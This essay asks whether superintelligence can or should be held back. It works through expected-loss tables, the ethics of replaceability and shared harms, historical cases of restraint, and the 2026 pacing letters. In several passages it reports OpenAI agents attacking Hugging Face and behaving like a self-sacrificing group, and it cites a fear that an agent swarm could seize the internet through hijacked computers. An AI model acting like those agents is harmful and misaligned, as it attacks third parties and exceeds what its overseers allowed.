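An attempt at something impossible can still have large effects. Alchemists could not turn base metals into gold by chemistry, but in 1669 the German alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus by boiling down a large quantity of urine while trying to make gold. Phosphorus later went into matches and incendiary bombs. The fact that Brand would never make gold was no reason for his neighbours to ignore his experiments.

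If superintelligence is impossible, a treaty whose only benefit was to prevent it would be a waste of effort. But companies trying to build it would still be building data centres, replacing workers and releasing powerful systems. Such systems can do harm without being superintelligent, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did. Transformative AI might also be possible even if superintelligence isn't, and then most questions about jobs, power and safety would remain.

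Impossibility would also remove the main reason for racing. A government that believed superintelligence was impossible would have no reason to fear that a rival would build it first, and investors would have no reason to fund it. Impossibility would therefore be at least as good an argument against spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the attempt as against regulation, and it is strange to hear it used only against regulation.

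### If it is only likely or unlikely

Few people are entitled to complete certainty that transformative AI is inevitable or impossible, so most have to consider what happens if they are wrong. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian philosopher who wrote against the Stoics around AD 200, argued on these grounds that it is safer not to believe in fate. As Hildebrandt explains his argument, if everything is fated and people wrongly believe that they have a choice, they do what they were always going to do, and are wrong only in words. If they do have a choice and wrongly believe that everything is fated, they may neglect things they ought to have done.

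If the arrival of superintelligence is inevitable but other outcomes are not, people who spend money trying to prevent it could have spent that money on something useful. Deciding whether to act therefore means weighing this mistake against the mistake of doing nothing when superintelligence could have been prevented, by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

In this invented example, superintelligence either arrives whatever people do, arrives unless people act to prevent it, or never arrives. If it arrives in an unprepared world, the average loss is 100 units. An attempt at prevention adds 2 units of loss. Preparation adds 5 but reduces the loss from an arrival by a quarter. The table gives the expected loss under four sets of beliefs. The figures under each heading are the probabilities of the three possibilities, in the order given above.

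| Policy | Likely (80%, 10%, 10%) | Fixed (100%, 0%, 0%) | Unlikely (5%, 5%, 90%) | Impossible (0%, 0%, 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Try to prevent it | 82 | 102 | 7 | 2 |
| Prepare for it | 72.5 | 80 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Do both | 67 | 82 | 10.75 | 7 |

Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely should both try to prevent it and prepare for it. The attempt at prevention will be wasted in nine cases out of ten, either because superintelligence arrives anyway or because it was never going to. It is still worth making, because success in the tenth case adds 100 and the attempt subtracts only 2. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive should only prepare. Someone who thinks it very unlikely should try to prevent it but not prepare, because preparation takes too many resources for something that probably won't happen. Doing nothing is best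 only in the last column, and only because the table leaves out the harm that a failed attempt to build superintelligence could do.

Other numbers would give other answers. With these numbers, what makes prevention worthwhile is the probability that the outcome *depends* on what people do, and not the overall probability of arrival. If *q* is the probability that action would make the difference, *L* the loss it would avoid and *c* its cost, people should act when

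*q* × *L* > *c*

Someone who says "it's 90% likely, so why bother?" has mentioned none of these three quantities. Someone who expects superintelligence to be good can use the same rule to decide whether to help bring it about, with *L* as the benefit people would otherwise miss.

### When doing nothing is right

Inaction is sometimes the correct choice, most clearly when nothing that matters about the outcome depends on what people do, as for the passenger in Brennan's rocket. Showing that AI will arrive isn't enough to show that it is such a case. Someone might try to show this by combining Amodei's view that nobody can stop AI with Yampolskiy's view that nobody can control a superintelligence, though each rejects the other's view. Even if both views were correct, a complete case for inaction would also have to show that nobody can change the date. If a superintelligence were certain to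 kill everyone, delaying it by one year would give about eight billion people another year of life.

Inaction is also right when acting costs more than its expected benefit. In the example above, an attempt at prevention with only a 1% chance of making the difference would be worth 1 unit and cost 2. That is a good reason not to make the attempt, and it does not depend on inevitability. A very large *L* can make acting seem worthwhile at almost any *q*, so people who rely on enormous stakes should be able to explain where their estimate of *q* comes from.

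An attempt can also backfire. Suppose it has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 100, but also an 8% chance of causing an equal loss, perhaps because it lets a more reckless builder take the lead. The expected gain falls from 10 units to 2, which only just covers the cost. If the chance of backfiring were any higher, it would be better to do nothing or look for a safer way to act.

Sometimes it is better to wait. Suppose that in a year people will learn whether superintelligence can be stopped. In the "likely" case, acting now has an expected gain of 10 − 2 = 8. If people wait, they will act only if they learn that action will work, so the expected gain is 0.1 × (100 − 2) = 9.8. Waiting is better as long as the attempt would work as well next year as it would now. If the delay reduced its chance of success by a fifth, the expected gain from waiting would be only 7.8, and it would be better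 to act at once. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is decades away therefore has a reasonable argument for putting off expensive measures, but not for ignoring signs that it is closer than expected.

All of these calculations treat "people" as making one decision together. A single engineer or company has a further reason to suspect that *q* is close to zero, since somebody else might do the same work anyway.

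## Whether one person or company makes a difference

People may be able to change an outcome together even when it looks fixed to each of them separately. For example, an engineer asked to help build superintelligence might say, "If I don't, someone else will."

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover found this argument hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He was also suspicious of it because it excuses so much, including working as a hired killer, since someone else would always take the job.

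### How much of the work would a substitute do?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person or company did not. Suppose a researcher turns down a job at an AI company. The company has a 90% chance of finding a substitute, who would be 80% as productive. On average it gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the work the researcher would have done, and loses the other 28%. If *r* is the chance of finding a substitute and *s* is the substitute's productivity compared with the researcher's, the share lost is

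1 − *r* × *s*

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would save nine, she makes a difference of only one life a week. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours used to reason like this, sometimes as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for oversimplifying the idea. The simple version leaves out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that the person who gets the offer is probably the best candidate, and that the substitute has to leave another job or give up the chance of one.

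That last effect can be large. Suppose the substitute comes from a rival AI company, which then looks for a replacement outside the industry, with the same 90% chance of finding one who is 80% as good. The first company still loses 28%, but the industry loses 1 − 0.72² = 48%, because it has made two imperfect replacements. With three companies in the chain, the industry loses 63%.

Some employers don't have a fixed number of jobs. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, mentions the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take a job from anyone else, so *r* is zero, and if they refuse to join, the firm loses all the work they would have done.

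A refusal can also make things worse. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man called George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory and learns that the next candidate would do it with far more zeal. If that candidate is certain to accept and would get 20% more done, George's refusal increases the output of weapons by 20%.

### Are AI researchers hard to replace?

The main evidence that AI companies are short of talent is how much they pay. Meta offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average stake of its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) infers a talent shortage from the high salaries and fast hiring, which would mean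 that an extra person gets extra work done.

This evidence is stronger for a few stars than for the typical employee. An early employee's shares may be worth a fortune because the company grew, even if the company could easily replace them today. Companies also bid for each other's researchers, and a huge offer may partly reflect the value of taking someone away from a rival. A researcher's move between two AI companies may therefore matter a lot to both companies but have little effect on the pace of AI. Leaving the industry should affect that pace more.

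In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours warns people at frontier companies that their rare influence "may disappear soon". That influence could well shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, since almost any researcher would then be easier to replace.

### What else a refusal does

Glover thinks the common reply to the scientist, "What if everyone did that?", doesn't help. A full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that an equally able person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. Leaving out what others will do can change the answer, but following the test can then lead to disaster. A country might disarm alone, for instance, because it would be good if every country disarmed.

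Glover prefers to look at the side effects of a scientist's decision to take or refuse a job in weapons research. A scientist who refuses could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who takes the job instead may never have cared whether their research was useful. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research if he accepts and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing on principle also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting sacked. This scientist would have to keep up a lie for years, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

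Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that quitting can have side effects much larger than the loss of one person's work. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He acknowledged that leaving would not by itself slow the race, but 100 million people saw his posts explaining the decision, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with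 our lives* (2026).

Soon afterwards, Amodei called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI progress. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon had helped make the public receptive. It is hard to tell whether Coxon changed what any company did. Amodei gave other reasons for his call, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Glover concedes that side effects won't always count against taking the job. Few people have Bertrand Russell's influence, and an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting. Coxon's resignation in protest reached 100 million readers even though Coxon wasn't well known, but the hundredth researcher to resign this way will not reach that many.

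Glover describes a kind of side effect he calls a spiral, in which one person's act influences others, whose acts influence still others, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it. If each refusal leads to an average of 0.5 more, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and if each leads to an average of 0.9 more, the total is 10. Coxon seems to have hoped for something like this. In the version of his posts that Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will start or how steep it will be.

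### Shares and thresholds

Even someone whom nobody would replace may think their part is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with uneasy consciences, and this time each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Since nobody can notice the loss of one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), even though the villagers have still lost their lunch.

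Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, someone who commits one of a hundred acts that together do noticeable harm has done a hundredth of it. Suppose that a company's 5,300 employees together bring superintelligence forward by a year. Divided equally, that is about an hour and 40 minutes per employee. Across eight billion people, each employee's share adds up to about 1.5 million years of human life. Each employee's share of the harm would be enormous if superintelligence killed everyone, as would their share of the benefit if it cured most diseases.

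Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that we should credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. If five people save 25 lives when four could have done it, each has a share of five lives, but any one of them could have left to save someone else and all 25 would still have been saved. He is right about cases like this, where some of the effort is surplus. Glover's principle is safer because he applies it only to harms that come in degrees, like hunger, and treats votes differently. An election is decided at an exact number of votes, and a vote that doesn't bring the total to that number has no effect on who wins.

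For cases with a threshold, Kagan uses probability. His butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to the rearing and slaughter of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many others have bought one should therefore expect a purchase to add

(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it. More generally, someone with a 1 in *n* chance of triggering a harm of size *B* does an expected harm of *B*/*n*. A small chance of tipping a large outcome can be a good reason to act or to hold back.

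Kagan's figure of 1 in 25 assumes that the customer has no special information. The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that customers often have some. Supply chains contain slack that absorbs small changes, so the chance that one purchase triggers anything may be far below 1 in *n*. Suppose a supplier changes its order by 1,000 chickens whenever weekly sales cross a multiple of 1,000. The table gives the expected effect of one extra purchase if sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100.

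| Average weekly sales | Chance that one purchase changes the order | Expected extra chickens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 3 in 100 million | 0.00003 |
| 11,000 | 1 in 250 | 4 |

The average effect of buying one chicken is a good estimate only for a customer who has no idea where the threshold lies. A customer who knows more might find that the effect is almost nothing or several times the average. One employee's effect on an AI company can vary in the same way. A company with 5,300 employees won't cancel a model because one of them leaves, but a team of six that checks models before release might well be unable to do its job with five.

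Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. He argues that some switch must still make a difference to the pain, so anyone who flips one takes a risk. Another philosopher, Julia Nefsky, replies that perhaps no single switch does. If she is right, the chance of making a difference can't explain why flipping a switch is wrong, and people would need something like Glover's shares to explain it.

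### One company's example

Companies can influence each other in the ways that Glover describes for scientists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its responsible practices attract recruits, which puts pressure on rivals to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". Fore reports that in 2024 Amodei put the number of recruits needed at five.

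Taken literally, that is a threshold case. Five candidates who don't know how many others have spoken up each have a one in five chance of being the one who gets the rival to change. But if a sixth candidate would have spoken up a month later, any one of the five could have stayed silent and delayed the change by only a month. So replaceability reduces the credit for good acts as well as the blame for bad ones.

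There is some evidence besides Amodei's word. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

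A company can copy a rival's promise more easily than it can keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says that the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to candidates.

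### Joining in order to do it better

MacAskill's best example of someone who did good inside a bad organisation is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to ordinary jobs, such as that of an oil company engineer who gives away much of her salary. The pollution would have happened without her, but the donations would not. The same could hold for an employee of an AI company who has $40 million of shares.

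A writer on Oxford's Uehiro blog objects that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the harm they caused. That objection compares a whole industry's harm with its earnings, while MacAskill compares one person with their substitute, which is the right comparison for someone choosing a job. But his argument works only if a substitute is nearly certain and would be nearly as good at the job. Otherwise, a donor may be responsible for about 28% of a very large harm.

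The usual argument for joining an AI company is about the work itself. 80,000 Hours thinks that some safety and security jobs at frontier companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because insiders have stronger models and more computing power. Staff can also object to what their employer does. According to 80,000 Hours' page for frontier employees, OpenAI employees' complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments.

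The main reply is that people who join the race speed it up. 80,000 Hours says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies do so, including jobs in marketing and fundraising. It suggests avoiding work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI sooner, though it allows exceptions. Safety research can have this effect too. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and probably sped up the whole field. (Slowing down has a possible cost as well. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, progress may be more sudden when it resumes.)

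People who join may also change their minds for bad reasons. MacAskill mentions the influence of colleagues, and 80,000 Hours mentions pay that makes it hard to leave. MacAskill suggests announcing one's intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

The same dispute arises over founding a company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Amodei writes that they hoped founding it would lower the overall risk. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon said people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe someone less careful will get there first if they don't, which he called a "hubristic gamble". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its own practices are far from good enough.

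Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% and that a careful new company would cut it by a tenth, to 18%, by setting an example. Suppose also that the company brings superintelligence forward by a year, and that each year of preparation cuts the risk by a tenth. Losing that year raises the risk back to 18% ÷ 0.9 = 20%, so the company has no net effect on the risk. If it brings superintelligence forward by two years, the risk rises to about 22%.

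Amodei has argued that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast if one company stopped. If so, Anthropic has hardly sped anything up, and setting a good example has almost no downside. But he also admits that the example works best when Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company well ahead of its rivals is hard to replace, so it can't easily claim that those rivals would have done the same without it. Amodei notes that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. Anthropic says that it has at times given up large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The best evidence of whether it is racing in order to set an example is probably how much more of that lead it would give up.

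### Blame without a difference

Suppose a researcher is fully replaceable, meaning that someone equally able and careful is certain to take the job if they refuse it, and that refusing would have no side effects. Taking the job then makes no difference to what happens. Drago complains that people who call technology inevitable use this reasoning to make themselves "blameless".

Someone can be to blame for an act even if it makes no difference to the outcome. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting a person a moment before a hitman would have, which is wrong even though the victim would have died anyway. If blame required making a difference, a killer would be innocent whenever someone else was ready to kill the same victim.

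Glover is wary of the opposite view, which he finds in a line from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He thinks people who live by it may keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Glover thinks Jim should accept. If Jim couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would admire his horror of killing but still think the decision wrong, because judging an act is different from judging the person who does it.

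But if Jim refused, nineteen more people would die, while a replaceable researcher who refused would be the only one to lose anything. Glover's objection to clean hands therefore doesn't apply to the researcher. If someone else would do all the harm in the job, they would also do all the good, so being replaceable is no reason to accept it. That leaves the researcher to weigh the salary against willingly taking part in something they think should not happen.

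Researchers' own beliefs matter a great deal here. A researcher who has good grounds for believing that superintelligence will be safe differs from Glover's scientist, who agreed that nobody should do the work. Coxon says that many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Those who carry on only because they think AI will be built anyway are in the scientist's position. Any who carry on because they think they are lowering the risk are more like Jim, although Jim knew how many people he would save.

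## Whether valuable technologies have been held back

"Someone else will build it anyway" is a better excuse if no one has ever held back a valuable technology. Barnett and colleagues come close to claiming that no one has, but only for technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages.

### What would count as evidence

An unbuilt technology is evidence of restraint only if somebody could have built it and had a good reason to. The physicist Edward Teller once planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, but a country that already had ordinary hydrogen bombs would have gained little from it.

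AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. Its researchers look for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm other people. A company that shelves a drug for fear of lawsuits doesn't qualify, because it is protecting only itself.

The kind of restraint people achieved also matters. Delay means the technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. Limitation means it exists, but fewer people have it or they use it less. Abandonment means people who could have it give it up for good. Gaining a few more years for safety research requires only delay, but preventing superintelligence permanently requires everyone capable of building it to abandon it.

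The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes all three in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of the delays were very long. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks neural networks may also have been delayed by decades because early money and hardware went to a rival approach. But nobody in these cases was deliberately holding back from a technology they knew to be valuable.

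Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, and says that many need much more analysis. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

Maas also argues that we probably underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but mostly forget the proposals that nobody carried out. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is probably right, but lists of abandoned projects are biased the other way, because they include many bad ideas that people would have dropped even without any worry about the risks.

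### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal, and today there are nine.

Kennedy may simply have been too gloomy, but he said this would happen unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, and people did try. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests later that year, and in 1968 countries began signing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

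Maas reports that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different country, and ten countries succeeded (today's nine nuclear powers, plus South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them), then about 70% stopped before they had a bomb. Many of those countries could have built one. Sweden, for example, gave up a serious programme in the 1960s.

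Barnett and colleagues point instead to the countries that built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Both facts are true. A high rate of abandonment can keep a weapon rare without coming close to preventing it. For example, if ten countries each have a 70% chance of giving up a weapon and decide independently, the chance that all ten give it up is 0.7^10, or about 3%. With only two countries, it would be 49%.

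In practice, countries' decisions about nuclear weapons depend partly on what their rivals do. Pakistan built a bomb largely because India was building one, while Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes at about the same time and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Many of the countries that held back also had an ally with nuclear weapons, whose protection was a substitute for having their own. The United States, for example, protected South Korea and Taiwan while pressing them to stop their programmes. The restraint of protected countries is a less useful precedent for the leaders of an AI race, who have nobody ahead of them to offer protection.

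The hydrogen bomb is the closest case to an attempt to stop a decisive weapon before anyone had it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop one. President Truman ordered the work to proceed. The United States tested a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He may have been right, but his claim was never tested because the United States went ahead.

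### The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon ended its offensive programme. A treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, but it included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, said after his own defection that he had believed the Americans were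 cheating too.

A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a large state hid the fact that it was growing them for weapons for more than fifteen years. This is the best historical argument against relying on a treaty when nobody can check compliance.

Still, the United States did not restart its own programme, and Soviet cheating never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Nixon could be wrong about Soviet compliance without putting the United States in grave danger. The same mistake about AI would be disastrous for other countries if a single secret project could build a superintelligence that overpowered everyone else.

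### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976.

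The technology was valuable, and the delay was short. By 1978 scientists working with the new company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Asilomar did much to keep research from getting ahead of knowledge about its risks, but while scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Asilomar is weak evidence against that warning, because biotechnology companies barely existed in 1975.

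Human cloning has been held back for longer so far. Scottish scientists produced the sheep Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Barnett and colleagues set the case aside because cloning would take so long to produce benefits.

They are right that the temptation is weak. Cloning often fails (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and people who want children nearly always have a better way to have them. Opposition within a field also may not stop someone who thinks the reward is worth it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try.

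### Exported machines and encryption

Britain banned the export of textile machinery during the industrial revolution and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789, and soon helped build a working mill in Rhode Island. Barnett and colleagues mention that smugglers also took designs abroad, and that industries grew elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. Parliament repealed the last of the export ban in 1843.

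In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which was designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials unlock them with a warrant, but few people bought it. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, spread worldwide over the internet. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, Zimmermann's, it investigated him for three years and then closed the case without bringing charges. The government lifted most of the export limits in 2000.

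Britain wanted to keep its machines for itself, and the American government relied on strong encryption for its own secrets, so neither government was trying to prevent the technology itself. Their failures are therefore better evidence about export controls than about a pause. They suggest that a government will struggle to contain anything a person can remember or send as a file, including training methods and a finished AI model. They are less relevant to advanced chips, which can't be sent as files and are made in factories too complex to memorise.

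### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the six cases. The entries are rough judgements, and someone could reasonably argue with several of them.

| Technology | Advantage to those who have it | Substitute | Ease of hiding it | Who could do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within years | An ally's protection | Hard | Dozens of states | Nine states have them |
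| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Easy | Dozens of states | Most states renounced them, but some cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | None for many uses | Easy until publication | A small field of scientists | Short delay |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other ways to have children | Fairly easy | Many laboratories | No known case |
| Textile machines | Large, within years | Hand work, at higher cost | Easy to smuggle | Anyone with capital and a skilled mechanic | Spread despite the ban |
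| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Weaker encryption | Very easy | Anyone with a computer | Spread despite the controls |

Valuable technologies seem much easier to hold back when substitutes exist. CFCs, which are not in the table, are an example. These chemicals were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer. After governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, manufacturers could sell other chemicals that did much the same job. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

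Having few actors also makes restraint easier, but it isn't enough. Only two countries pursued the hydrogen bomb at first, and both built it. Researchers in the small field of recombinant DNA readily held back because they knew each other and gave up little by waiting.

In none of these cases did everyone capable of building a technology permanently give up a quick and overwhelming advantage, so the record is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' claim. But it supports the claim only weakly, because the claim applies to very few of the cases. It applies well to the hydrogen bomb. It applies to the atomic bomb only if one counts the failed attempts after 1945 to put atomic weapons under international control, since the Americans who built the first one were in a hurry to get it.

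A rough rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed shows how little two cases can establish. If *n* attempts out of *n* have failed, and one knows nothing else, the chance that the next attempt will also fail is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After two failures, the figure is 75%, and it would take 18 failures in a row to reach 95%. Barnett and colleagues also know that states have strong incentives to build such things, which should raise the figure. But then their argument rests mostly on those incentives, which makes it the argument from competition again.

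The record better supports the claim that technologies can be delayed or limited. Dozens of countries have gone without nuclear weapons for sixty years, which few people in 1963 would have predicted. Limitation may help much less with AI, because restricting superintelligence to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, would do little to reassure anyone who thinks one is enough to cause a disaster.

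Maas doesn't expect AI to be an easy case either. He finds that a country or organisation acting alone was more likely to give up a technology when the work was long and uncertain and brought no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Companies can sell each new AI model as they go, whereas a half-built atomic bomb has no commercial value. AI also lacks many of the features that made it possible for countries to ban weapons together. Maas concludes only that restraint is worth keeping as a backup strategy, and that its record is better than people at the time often expected.

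### The 2026 letter and the call for pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no company did. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

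By July 2026 many people inside the AI companies had begun to ask for a way to slow down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after the letter appeared, and the number later rose to 1,386.

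The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz quotes a tally in which they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and Google DeepMind's. Those shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Elon Musk's company xAI was notably absent.

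Amodei asked for a slowdown on September 12 and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group whose members sacrificed themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

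Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not slow anything by itself. Amodei thinks it is still the key step, because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

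Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." It is easy to agree that everyone should slow down when nobody has yet set a pace. Outlook India pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk's reply committed him to no particular policy.

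### Washington and Beijing

Both governments objected within days. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

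Trump rejected the slowdown itself, while the Chinese criticism was mostly about the chip restrictions that Amodei wanted to keep. The Chinese spokesperson also said that all parties should work together on AI, though that may be only diplomatic language. But Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown while asking the United States to preserve its lead, so China's refusal doesn't tell us how it would answer a more equal offer.

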